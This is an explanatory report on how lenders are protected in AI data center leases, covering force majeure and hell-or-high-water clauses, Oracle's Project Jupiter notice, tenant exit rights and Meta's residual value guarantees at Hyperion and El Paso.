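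Lenders like such broad wording because rent can stop for reasons that a simple exclusion for payments would not cover. In 2020 a New York trial court held in a preliminary ruling that the pandemic was a "casualty" under a takeaway restaurant's lease, which suspended rent when fire or another casualty made the premises unusable (ICSC, *General Session 3 The COVID Litigation Update Materials*). In June of that year an Illinois bankruptcy court found that a stay-at-home order had triggered the force majeure clause in a restaurant's lease (Winston & Strawn, *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Stay at Home Order Triggers Force Majeure Clause*, 2020). The rent fell in proportion to the revenue lost from indoor dining (Pillsbury, *Tour de Force*).

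American courts generally enforce hell-or-high-water clauses between businesses. For many equipment leases, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, has much the same effect without a special clause. Once a business accepts equipment under a finance lease, it must pay even if the equipment doesn't perform as expected. That could matter for leased AI chips, though the rule doesn't bind a customer until it accepts them. The rule doesn't cover buildings, so a data center landlord has to write the protection into the lease.

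Banks that buy the right to a customer's payments also rely on these clauses. Mondaq's *You Have to Keep Paying No Matter What* reports that one Bank of America company had filed more than 70 lawsuits in one California county since 2020 to collect from Oracle's software customers. The article takes the customers' side and argues that the clause may not be enforceable in California. The cases concern software financing, and the count doesn't show how many the bank won. But they suggest that lenders should expect some customers to stop paying and contest the debt, even when the wording looks absolute.

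A lease can contain both a hell-or-high-water clause and a force majeure clause. The first may protect rent that is already due, while the second changes when rent falls due or how much the tenant owes at first. Oracle's New Mexico lease reportedly works this way. A source told Reuters that Oracle could not terminate the lease but could pay a lower rent for longer (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays*, 2026).

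Clifford Chance, a law firm that has worked on financings for Meta and Oracle sites, recommends in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that a tenant get a proportional rent reduction, up to a cap, but no right to end the lease when the grid cuts a site's power. The firm also describes leases under which the tenant pays full rent first and receives any credit only after the lenders have been paid. For sites still under construction, it favors rent that starts on a fixed date. Otherwise, even an unconditional duty to pay may not begin until the building is ready, and lenders would have no rent to rely on during a construction delay.

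### A six-month permit delay under three leases

Suppose the hypothetical campus will run on its own gas plant, and the tenant has promised to obtain the permit. The developer finishes the building on time, and rent of $300 million a year should begin on January 1. The permit comes six months late, so the site has no power until July 1. Over those six months the project company owes its lenders $100 million, including $70 million of interest.

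| Lease | Rent due for the six months | Project company's income after running costs | Main danger for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date, no force majeure clause | $150 million, but the tenant may contest it | $130 million if the tenant pays | A lawsuit lasts longer than the reserves |
| Tenant may postpone rent | None | None | The reserves run out before rent begins |
| Unconditional rent from the fixed date | $150 million | $130 million | The tenant can't or won't pay |

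Without a force majeure clause, the tenant would have to argue impossibility or frustration, and would probably lose because it had agreed to get the permit. But the project company needs $100 million by the end of June, so a court victory two years later would come too late.

If the tenant may postpone rent, it still pays the full $3 billion eventually, but the project company has to find the $100 million elsewhere. Receiving ten years of income six months late also reduces the income's present value by about $60 million at the loan's 7 percent interest rate.

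Under the unconditional lease, the coverage ratio stays at 1.3 throughout the delay. The tenant pays $150 million in rent for a building it cannot use, and if it has already bought its chips, they lose about $550 million in value in the meantime. A large cloud company could absorb these losses, but a neocloud might run out of money, leaving the lenders with a strong claim against a tenant that could not pay.

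A lease that only lowers the rent falls in between. If the tenant pays enough to leave the project company $70 million for the six months, the company can pay the interest but falls $30 million short on principal. Full rent in the second half would bring the year's income to $200 million, exactly what the company owes its lenders for the year, with no margin.

The result would change if the developer had promised to obtain the permit and the lease counted power as part of delivery. July 1 is 181 days after January 1, so a tenant with a 180-day long-stop date could leave just as the power came on. A force majeure clause that covered permit delays would keep the tenant in the lease, but a hell-or-high-water clause that took effect only on delivery would not, because the tenant would not yet owe rent.

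## Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico

On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, an unfinished data center campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle has agreed to lease. Oracle wanted to delay part of its payments if the power supply was late. Bankers were still citing the notice in October as a reason to read leases more carefully. But people who described the lease to reporters said Oracle cannot leave the lease and must cover the cost of the debt during a delay. If they are right, a delay would first hurt the site's owner, Blue Owl, and its lenders would be better protected than most.

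### The campus and its $18 billion loan

Stack Infrastructure, a Blue Owl subsidiary, is developing Project Jupiter in Santa Teresa, near the Mexican border. Oracle is leasing the campus to supply OpenAI with computing capacity. It should provide 2.45 gigawatts and open in 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle's promise to lease the campus helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks in 2025 (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*).

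A source told Reuters that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. If that were all the equity, the $18 billion loan would make up about 86 percent of the total. Sun (2025) describes Blue Owl's data center deals as typically 80 percent debt and 20 percent equity, which would require $4.5 billion of equity for a loan of this size. Other investors may hold the remaining $1.5 billion, or this deal may carry more debt than usual.

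The owners may also need to borrow again. At the building costs Van Nieuwerburgh gives for a 200-megawatt campus, the buildings for 2.45 gigawatts would cost about $27 billion, excluding any power plant or chips, while the loan and Blue Owl's equity total $21 billion. New lenders would want to know how the power problem had turned out.

### A permit, a pipeline and a court order

Oracle plans to run the campus on fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. The fuel cells need a state air quality permit and a pipeline to bring the gas, and both ran into problems in the summer of 2026.

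The permit needs a public hearing, which the state first set for October 19. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the project would emit a projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque, and that many lawmakers and community groups opposed it. At the end of July, the hearing was moved up to September 14. *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026) reports that environmental lawyers worried this was too fast.

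The New Mexico Supreme Court then stayed the entire permit case and suspended an emergency authorization that had let builders use water from a new well, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*. The court refused a request to let part of the case resume, so no hearing took place on September 14. On September 17, a week before the notice became public, it voted unanimously to lift the stay and rejected an environmental group's challenge, as Salas (2026) reports in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

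The state refused the pipeline's route twice, and its date slipped to February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. That still left time before the data center's 2028 opening, but only if a third attempt at a route succeeded.

In early September, Oracle told county commissioners that the campus could buy power from a grid provider if the air permit fell through, although the change might need another county review (Willis, 2026, *Oracle says Project Jupiter could turn to grid power*). It said this in public about two weeks before anyone reported the notice.

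Lenders could have foreseen some of these problems. Local people had been fighting the project since at least 2025, the year the banks made the loan. In December 2025 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Fortune (2025) that Project Jupiter was a likely candidate for delay. If Oracle and Blue Owl ever disputed whether the delay was foreseeable, Blue Owl could cite this early opposition. Oracle could fairly answer that nobody knew then that the state would refuse the pipeline twice or that a court would halt the permit.

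### What Oracle sent and what the lease reportedly says

The notice concerned payments that were not yet due. Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus did not open in 2028 as planned, and was not trying to leave. Peck compares the notice to an "FYI" that reserved Oracle's right to pay later. An early wire story, KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, instead described the aim as protection from potential cost increases. The two aims could overlap, since a late campus usually costs more, but paying rent later is a much narrower request than refusing to share extra costs.

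The most detailed account of the lease comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, whom Reuters quoted in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg. This person said that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, is responsible for securing the power, and pays the debt costs. During development, Oracle also pays a lower rent that gives Blue Owl a 9 percent annual return on its equity. The return should rise to about 11 percent once the campus is complete. A successful force majeure claim would prolong the lower rent and delay the higher rent, which Blue Owl would still collect for as long as originally planned.

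The Wall Street Journal reported that the lease has hell-or-high-water terms. In a blog post summarizing that report, *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, Mark (2026) says Oracle must pay whether or not the campus has power.

These accounts are consistent if the unconditional promise covers the debt costs and whichever rent applies at the time, but the date the higher rent starts can move. If that date is fixed, the notice may have very little effect. A lender would need to read the clause to know which is the case.

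| Reported point | Where it comes from | What the companies have said |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle sent a force majeure notice | Bloomberg, then Reuters' source | Blue Owl's statement refers to "this notice" |
| The campus might open late | The reported purpose of the notice | Oracle says the project is on schedule |
| Oracle cannot end the lease | Reuters' source and the Wall Street Journal | Blue Owl says the financial commitments have not changed, without listing them |
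| Oracle must secure the power | Reuters' source | Oracle has discussed power options with the county, but its statement does not mention the lease |
| Oracle pays the debt costs during a delay | Reuters' source | Neither statement mentions it |
| Blue Owl has $3 billion invested and earns 9 percent, then about 11 percent | Reuters' source | Neither statement mentions it |

Oracle said that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule" and that it was committed to New Mexico. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* also paraphrases Oracle as saying that the notice did not mean an exit and that both sides remained aligned. Oracle could believe all of this and still send the notice, because the notice was about a delay that might happen.

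Oracle may also have sent the notice to meet a deadline. The state Supreme Court had halted the permit case by August 24, so a 30-day notice deadline, at the long end of the usual range, would have run out around September 23. Nobody has reported the deadline in Oracle's lease or the exact event the notice relied on, but if the deadline is typical, Oracle's lawyers might have sent the notice even if they thought the campus would probably open on time.

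The reassuring terms also deserve some caution. Blue Owl and the banks would benefit if investors believed that Oracle had to keep paying, and nobody outside the deal knows whether the unnamed sources had ties to either. The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported terms similar to those Reuters reported, which makes the terms more credible, but all three may have spoken to the same few people.

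### Who would pay for a one-year delay

Based on Reuters' figures, Blue Owl earns about $270 million a year while the campus is under development and would earn about $330 million a year once it is complete. If the campus opened a year late and the force majeure claim succeeded, Blue Owl would receive roughly $60 million less that year, or 2 percent of its investment.

Blue Owl would eventually recover some of that $60 million, because it would still collect the higher rent for the full term and Oracle's payments would end a year later. The delay's net cost to Blue Owl depends on how much it could otherwise have earned in that extra year by leasing the campus to another tenant or selling it. That might be very little if the buildings are out of date by then, and the extra year of rent from Oracle would be worth having.

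The lenders' position depends on who pays the interest. At 7 percent, the rate on the hypothetical loan used earlier, interest on $18 billion would be about $1.26 billion a year once the developers had drawn the full amount. If Oracle pays it, the lenders are paid on time and the owner bears the $60 million. If Oracle didn't have to, the project company would need to pay the interest without a working data center, and Blue Owl's $3 billion would cover less than two and a half years of it.

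So the claim that Oracle pays the debt costs matters far more to the lenders than the force majeure claim. It is also one of the claims neither company has confirmed. On the same assumptions, Oracle pays around $1.5 billion a year during development, counting interest and Blue Owl's return, and postponing the higher rent would save it only about 4 percent of the full bill.

The $60 million may understate how much a delay would affect the lenders. "Debt costs" might mean only interest, which is normally all that borrowers pay on a construction loan. But if the higher rent is also meant to start repaying the $18 billion principal, a late start would delay those repayments too. On a 20-year schedule at 7 percent, about $440 million of principal would be due in the first year. The lenders would still be owed that money and would earn interest on it, but they would have $18 billion at risk for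 a year longer than planned.

Construction costs could also rise, and it's unclear from the reports who would pay the increase. Builders may charge more to stop and restart work, or to connect a different power supply. Since Oracle is reportedly responsible for power, it might have to pay for a switch from fuel cells to the grid. The developer would more likely pay for extra work on the buildings, and would need more equity or another loan to do so.

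### What could still go wrong for the lenders

Oracle and Blue Owl could disagree about when the higher rent starts. Oracle reportedly promised to obtain the power, so it would have to show that the permit and pipeline delays excused it from a risk it had accepted. They may not need to settle this until 2028, because Oracle owes the lower rent until then either way. If Oracle kept paying the debt costs during the dispute, the lenders could wait for the result, but the project would still be harder to refinance or sell.

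Refinancing is probably the lenders' more practical worry. If the loan dates from late 2025 and runs for four years, it falls due in late 2029. A campus that opened in mid-2028 would have about 16 months of full rent to show a new lender, but a one-year delay would cut that to about four months. The new lender might then charge a higher interest rate or lend less, and the existing banks might have to extend their loan until the campus had a longer record of rent payments.

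A longer delay would make the lenders depend even more on Oracle, because the buildings would be worth little to another tenant without power. The lenders' main asset would then be Oracle's promise to keep paying for them. Oracle can currently afford the payments. Interest is $1.26 billion a year, or about $315 million a quarter, while Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter it reported in September 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier.

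However, Oracle's operations did not bring in enough cash to pay for those projects. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $5 billion that quarter. It also has the lowest credit rating of the largest cloud companies. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader, whom Wheatley quotes, called Oracle's cash position the "most tenuous" among them and said that investors feared a longer wait for revenue it had already contracted. If the campus were late, Oracle would be paying for Project Jupiter without selling OpenAI any computing from it.

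Some of the same banks are also heavily exposed to Oracle elsewhere. Sumitomo Mitsui helped lead the $18 billion New Mexico loan. 董 lists another $38 billion for two other Oracle projects, led by MUFG and JPMorgan, and $7.1 billion for the first Stargate site, led by Société Générale. (Stargate is the building program for OpenAI that includes Project Jupiter.) These loans total about $63 billion. The banks have probably sold parts of them to other lenders, but whoever holds them now depends heavily on one tenant. Unconditional leases don't reduce that concentration, and if Oracle got into serious trouble, several of them would be in doubt at once.

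Hoffman (2026) argues in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that AI projects rely on so many linked loans, insurance policies and milestone payments that one failure can cause losses for financial backers and insurers. Project Jupiter supports part of this argument. A missing permit could delay the power, which would in turn delay the higher rent, the refinancing and Oracle's income from OpenAI. But under the reported lease, Oracle would absorb the effects of a missing permit before they reached the interest payments, as the lenders would have wanted. The lenders' direct exposure is to a failure by Oracle itself.

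### How analysts and bankers read the notice

Analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought the notice showed that Oracle's assessment of the risk had changed enough for it to want "legal cover". This seems broadly right, since companies don't usually send such notices about problems they consider trivial, and Oracle must have known that this one might become public. But a notice deadline could have forced Oracle to act on a fairly small risk, so the notice is stronger evidence that Oracle saw a possible delay than that it thought a delay was likely.

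Johnathan Owen, who manages investment-grade debt at TwentyFour Asset Management, sympathized with Oracle. He told Peck that a company would not want to make lease payments on a project that doesn't yet exist and earns it nothing. Peck adds that bond investors might take some comfort that big technology companies have leverage over their data center commitments.

That comfort depends on whether an investor holds Oracle's own bonds or the New Mexico project's debt. Oracle's bondholders benefit if Oracle saves cash by paying less rent, while a bank that lent to the project wants Oracle to pay whatever happens. The reported terms reduce this conflict, because Oracle would save only about $60 million a year, mostly at Blue Owl's expense. Such a small saving also gives Oracle's bondholders little reason for comfort, since Oracle reportedly has to keep paying most of what it owes on a campus that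 may not be working.

People familiar with the loan told The Information that it was well structured for the lenders and that a lack of power would not release Oracle from its lease payments. But one banker thought the notice might lead some banks to ask for stronger protection or reassess the risk of such loans, according to 董. Both views can be right, because a bank may be satisfied with the New Mexico lease and still examine the next one more closely if the tenant may be able to leave when power is late or may have no duty to pay interest during construction.

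The reading from The Information's sources best fits the reported terms. The notice gave lenders little reason to expect a loss on this loan, but it showed that a large tenant would use a contractual right to pay later even while publicly describing a project as on schedule. A lender to a weaker landlord would want to know what rights its tenant had.

### The power problem after September

In October, Oracle was considering trucking gas to the campus while the pipeline remained delayed (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Trucks might bring enough gas to start the first buildings, but they could hardly replace the pipeline for the whole campus. By a rough calculation, fuel cells producing 2.45 gigawatts would need more than 400 tanker loads of liquefied gas a day. Trucking the gas also would not remove the need for the air permit.

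The pipeline then faced a new challenge from New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who contested the project's federal environmental review, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter*. Three days later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) described emails in which state staff noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant. The higher estimates give opponents more to argue about at the hearing, though the state may still grant the permit.

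Oracle gave a tour of the site in October. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that crews were working on the buildings and their cooling equipment, but the developers had not started work on the power plant because they were waiting for the permit decision. This order of construction is uncomfortable for the lenders because their exposure was probably growing along with the buildings while the power supply was still uncertain.

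By the end of October the permit schedule was in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timeline unrealistic and reported that neither the state Environment Department nor the hearing officer was willing to make an official decision about it. The state and the developers then jointly asked to postpone the public hearing. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that this was the first time the developers had said they wanted to slow the permit down. In early November the finished buildings still had no power.

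The request might make sense even for a developer in a hurry, because opponents could use a rushed hearing as grounds to challenge the permit in court. But it could complicate Oracle's force majeure claim. Oracle would have to blame any late opening on events beyond its control, and Blue Owl could answer that the project's own side requested a postponement that caused some of the delay. Oracle might reply that the developers, not Oracle, made the request, and that the earlier court order and the pipeline refusals had already caused the delay. If the campus opens in 2028 after all, the two companies may never need to resolve this.

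## Exit rights after a data center opens

A customer may still be able to leave a data center after years of occupying it and paying its bills. Some contracts let it leave at any time for a fee, or without a fee if the service is bad enough. Many newer leases end after a few years unless the tenant renews. By then, lenders have usually recovered only a small part of their money. On the hypothetical campus, for example, about $1.65 billion of the $2 billion loan is still outstanding after five years.

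### Leaving for a fee

A termination-for-convenience clause lets the customer end the contract without giving a reason. The customer sends notice, keeps paying until the notice period ends, and then usually pays a fee. CoreWeave's leases at Ellendale work this way. Lenders can count on the rent for the notice period and any fee, so they need to know how the contract calculates that fee.

Suppose the tenant of the hypothetical campus pays $300 million a year under a ten-year lease and leaves after five years. A fee of one year's rent would reduce the debt from $1.65 billion to $1.35 billion. A fee equal to the present value of the remaining five years' rent would be about $1.23 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. That would still leave about $420 million of debt unpaid, because the loan takes 18 years to repay and the lease lasts ten.

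Clifford Chance recommends a fee based on the outstanding debt instead. That fee would be $1.65 billion, more than the $1.5 billion the tenant would pay by staying to the end of the lease. A tenant with no use for the building would do better to leave it empty and keep paying, so the exit clause would no longer threaten the lenders.

The law firm also calls termination for convenience a "non-starter" for a bond whose rating depends on the lease. But Applied Digital's noteholders accepted the Ellendale leases, so some investors will tolerate such a clause, presumably after checking the termination fee and asking for a higher return.

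A right to give back part of the space or power can do similar damage. If the tenant of the hypothetical campus gave back a fifth of it, rent would fall by $60 million a year. If running costs stayed the same, the coverage ratio would drop from 1.3 to 1, leaving the project company with no margin.

### Leaving because of poor service

Most data center contracts set a standard for power and cooling, and a compute contract also sets one for the chips. A promise of 99.99 percent availability, for instance, allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. If the supplier misses the standard, the customer first gets a service credit against its bill. The customer can usually end the contract only after serious or repeated failures, and only after giving notice and allowing time for repairs.

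A customer that leaves because the supplier is at fault normally owes no exit fee. Lenders can count on the rent the customer has already paid and on any reserves, but they lose the remaining rent and may be left with a building that has a record of outages.

One fault can lead to several credits. A failed cooling pump might trigger one credit for high temperatures, another for lost power to the racks, and a third for a slow repair. Clifford Chance recommends capping credits by month, by category and overall so that they can't accumulate like this. On the hypothetical campus, a cap of 20 percent of rent would leave the project company with at least the $200 million a year it owes its lenders. If credits reached 30 percent of rent, its income would fall to $170 million and its coverage ratio to 0.85.

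The firm would let a tenant leave over poor service only if the landlord's failure was chronic or serious and remained unfixed, and the tenant could leave only the affected part of the site. That limit helps but may not be enough. If the hypothetical campus had four equal halls and the tenant left one, income after running costs would fall to $185 million and the coverage ratio to about 0.93.

Compute contracts carry more of this risk because the seller also runs the chips. CoreWeave describes 98 percent of its revenue as take-or-pay, meaning customers owe the money whether or not they use the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, points out that customers owe this money only for capacity that CoreWeave makes available. The newsletter also describes a clause that lets OpenAI end an order after a 30-day force majeure delay and recover any unused prepaid fees. By then CoreWeave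 may have spent much of that money on the site.

In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion out of deferred revenue (money customers have paid for services they have not yet received) "as contracts became cancellable". CoreWeave has disclosed no termination or refund, and the phrase doesn't identify the clause that made the contracts cancellable, which may have nothing to do with poor service. Still, $1.9 billion is a large sum for a lender to have treated as committed if customers could ask for it back.

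### Short first terms and longer debts

A tenant with a short lease and renewal options can leave without a cancellation clause, because the lease ends on a fixed date unless the tenant gives notice, usually some months earlier, that it wants another term. A tenant that declines to renew generally owes nothing more unless it has also given a guarantee. Lenders can therefore count only on rent from the first term. According to Clifford Chance, rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that depend on the tenant's choice.

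This sharply limits how much a project can borrow against the rent alone. At a coverage ratio of 1.3, the hypothetical campus can pay its lenders $200 million a year. Over a 15-year first term, that would repay a loan of about $1.8 billion at 7 percent. Over ten years it would repay $1.4 billion, and over four years it would repay less than $0.7 billion, about a quarter of what the building and power supply cost.

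American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), attributes the shorter terms of newer leases to the equipment, whose main components last about four to six years. Once the first chips wear out or become outdated, the tenant has to buy replacements to keep using the building. It would rather not commit to 15 years of rent before it knows whether it will want to buy them.

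The equipment also explains why compute contracts are short. CoreWeave's long customer contracts run for four or five years, while its own building leases run for 12 to 15, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that one of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. The gap is much wider at two campuses that Meta is developing with outside investors. The bonds for the Hyperion campus in Louisiana fall due in 2049, according to AI CERTs, and those for the campus in El Paso, Texas, fall due in 2048, according to *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升* (赵).

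| Site or company | What the customer has committed to | Longest lease | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta: four years from 2029 | 20 years, if Meta keeps renewing | $27.3 billion, due 2049 |
| El Paso, Texas | Meta: four years from 2028 | 20 years, if Meta keeps renewing | $12.5 billion, due 2048 |
| CoreWeave | Its customers: four or five years on long contracts | 12 to 15 years, which CoreWeave owes its landlords | One loan runs about two years past the average customer contract |

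If CoreWeave leases a building for 15 years but its customer there has a five-year contract, the last ten years of the landlord's rent depend on compute contracts that nobody has signed yet.

A short contract can be safe for a lender if the loan is equally short. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million per megawatt a year on shorter contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on four- and five-year ones. Two years at $40 million bring in as much as four years at $20 million, so a lender repaid within those two years would be exposed to the customer for less time. CoreWeave says it designed a recent loan for shorter contracts. But CoreWeave can charge such prices only while capacity is scarce, and a lender whose loan outlasts the contract may have to rely on a much lower price later.

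### Meta's lease at Hyperion

Hyperion was the first complicated data center deal to get a bond rating, according to The Information, and other cash-rich technology companies see it as a model. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture building the campus, and Meta owns the other 20 percent. Beignet Investor, a separate company on Blue Owl's side of the venture, borrowed $27.3 billion to pay for the campus, which is just over two gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*.

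Meta set out the lease terms in its quarterly report for March 2026. The leases start in 2029, and each has a first term of four years with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta has committed to about $12.31 billion of rent for the first term, or about $3.1 billion a year. The first-term total is 45 percent of what Beignet borrowed.

Interest takes up much of this rent. AI CERTs puts the rate on the bonds at about 6.6 percent. If Beignet owed the full $27.3 billion when the rent began, and all the rent went to bondholders, it would still owe them about $22 billion when Meta could first leave in 2033. Bondholders are therefore relying on Meta to renew or to pay for leaving.

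The cost of equipment helps explain why Meta said it wanted "strategic optionality and flexibility". By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, equipping a campus as large as Hyperion costs about $58 billion, nearly five times the rent for a four-year term. Much of the first equipment will be near the end of its life in 2033, so the renewal will probably depend more on Meta's plans for AI than on the rent.

During the lease, the bondholders have little margin but face few surprises. Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the project will have $1.12 for every $1 of debt payments due. A fall of about 11 percent in income would use up that margin. However, findvalue23 reports in *Study* that Meta must pay full rent even if construction runs late, and gets the money back gradually through credits. Meta also covers construction costs above 105 percent of the budget.

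### How the residual value guarantee works

Meta's promise to pay if it leaves is a residual value guarantee. The contract sets a guaranteed value for each property, which falls over time. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease and the property is then worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta pays the difference:

payment = max(0, guaranteed value − market value)

If the contract also caps the payment, Meta owes the smaller of the shortfall and the cap. At Hyperion, the guaranteed values initially total about $28 billion. Under the formula in Meta's quarterly report, the company would owe the full guaranteed value only if the property were worth nothing.

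Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when Beignet owes bondholders $22 billion. Meta has not published the schedule by which the guarantee declines, so this example assumes a guaranteed value of $24 billion at that time.

| Market value of the campus | Meta's payment | Total from sale and guarantee | Left for the owners after repaying bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | None | $26 billion | $4 billion |
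| $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion | $2 billion |
| $5 billion | $19 billion | $24 billion | $2 billion |

Bondholders get their $22 billion in all three cases. The *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the arrangement, confirms that Beignet pays bondholders before Blue Owl's funds when it distributes the sale proceeds. The motion adds that Meta's parent company guarantees both the rent and the payment on exit. As long as Meta can pay, bondholders don't lose money if the value of the campus crashes.

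Bondholders could still lose money under different terms. If a separate cap limited the payment to $6 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, the total would be $21 billion, leaving bondholders $1 billion short. They would also lose if the guaranteed value fell faster than the debt. If the guaranteed value were $20 billion in 2033 and the campus were worth less than that, bondholders would be $2 billion short even after Meta had paid everything it owed.

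Hyperion's total guaranteed value starts about $0.7 billion above the debt. At El Paso, where Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment firm BlackRock, the guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion, or $0.5 billion above the debt. These margins are narrow, so a bondholder needs to compare the guaranteed value with the debt at every date when Meta can leave.

Both guarantees cover the first 16 years. Every four years, Meta decides whether to renew the lease, so its last decision should come at the end of year 16. If it renews then, it owes rent until year 20, around when the bonds fall due. The guarantees and the final lease term together seem to cover the life of the debt.

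Meta also calculates the payment separately for each property, which helps the lenders. Suppose Meta leaves two buildings, each with a guaranteed value of $3 billion, and one is worth $4 billion and the other $2 billion. Meta owes $1 billion on the second building. If the contract pooled them, the surplus on the first would cancel the shortfall on the second and Meta would owe nothing.

The guarantee also means Meta would gain little from leaving just to get a lower rent. A fall in rents can tempt away a tenant with a free exit, but it would also reduce the value of the campus and increase the payment Meta owes. Meta might still leave if it no longer needed the space. In the example with a $15 billion campus, leaving would cost $9 billion, while renewing for four years would cost about $12.3 billion if the rent stayed the same. Renewing would also leave Meta with a smaller guarantee to pay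 if it left at the next date.

Meta owes the payment only if "certain other conditions" are met, and bondholders need to know what those conditions are. 赵 reports that S&P said Meta can end the El Paso lease without penalty if a severe accident delays the project by more than 18 months. El Paso bondholders also have no direct claim on the physical site. An S&P analyst called that deal almost a copy of Hyperion, so an investor in either would want to check both points.

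### A strong promise that is hard to value

On August 15, 2026, Bloomberg reported that large technology companies had given about $70 billion of residual value guarantees and similar credit support. Modern Action's *Wall Street Considers Risks of AI Company Financing* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's description of them as "shadow credit backstops". They include chip makers' promises to support customers' borrowing and guarantees by tenants such as Meta.

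A month later, 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026) put the guarantees of the past year at up to $300 billion. Much of the increase came from a single promise of up to $105 billion, which Nvidia disclosed two days after Bloomberg's story. The two totals may also be based on different definitions of a guarantee. In November the Federal Reserve counted more than $2 trillion at seven companies, but that figure includes take-or-pay contracts (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). Chicago Booth's Hepp thinks nobody can reliably measure the support chip makers give their customers. Bloomberg's $70 billion is best read as an early count of a fast-growing total.

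The companies and many investors have a reasonable case for these arrangements. Meta gets a campus without committing to 20 years of rent, and bondholders get a promise from a company with excellent credit. S&P's analysts considered the Hyperion deal fairly risky on its own but much safer with Meta's backing, according to The Information. They rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's rating.

John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson also thinks the worry about such guarantees is excessive. 龙玥's *AI债务狂潮背后* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg a large payout would require a collapse in the growth of AI use. He was discussing guarantees on chips, but the argument applies to buildings too. CoreWeave has said that it signed a contract for Nvidia's A100 chips, which came out in 2020, at close to full price until 2029. That gives the argument some support, but one contract signed during a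 shortage is weak evidence of what a used chip or an empty campus will be worth in 2033.

Critics worry that the guarantee payments would fall due in a downturn. Analysts at the research firm CreditSights compared a chip maker's guarantee to selling a put option, which gives the buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price even if its value has fallen. The seller pays almost nothing in a boom but a great deal in a crash. If Meta left Hyperion in a slump, it might leave El Paso at around the same time, and the two guarantees start at a combined $41 billion.

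Meta could probably afford a payment of $9 billion, since it earned about $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. However, its free cash flow was only $784 million in the second quarter, according to 金融界, because it was investing heavily. If Meta were abandoning campuses, it would presumably also be buying fewer chips, which would free some cash for the guarantees. It would find a payment closer to $19 billion much harder to make in a bad year for its advertising business.

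The other complaint is that Meta's accounts make the cost hard to see. Under American accounting rules, a company includes rent from a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 percent. It records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if the payment is "probable", which means the lease must be likely to end. Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will renew. That is too low to count the renewal rent, and the 40 percent chance of leaving is too low to count the guarantee, so Meta records neither even though it can expect to pay one or the other.

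Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee. It does disclose a maximum exposure of $45.99 billion to the Hyperion venture, including the rent, the full guarantee and its own investment, so it is hard to argue that Meta is hiding the guarantee. But the maximum assumes that the campus becomes worthless, which makes it a poor guide to what Meta is likely to pay. Moody's wants companies to publish changes in the expected payment, which would warn investors if the risk were growing.

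Meta also keeps Beignet's debt off its balance sheet, on the grounds that it does not control the venture's most important decisions, which it concluded are those about finding new tenants or buyers for the campus. This fits a little awkwardly with Meta's view that a payment for leaving is not probable, because the venture would mostly need new tenants or buyers if Meta left. The two judgments can both be right, since an unlikely event can still have the largest effect on the venture's value. The auditor EY accepted Meta's treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgment, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

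Moody's said it might add expected renewal rent or guarantee payments to a company's debt when the reported figures looked too low. IFR contrasts this with S&P's opinion in October 2025, which let Meta raise the money without a direct effect on its credit profile.

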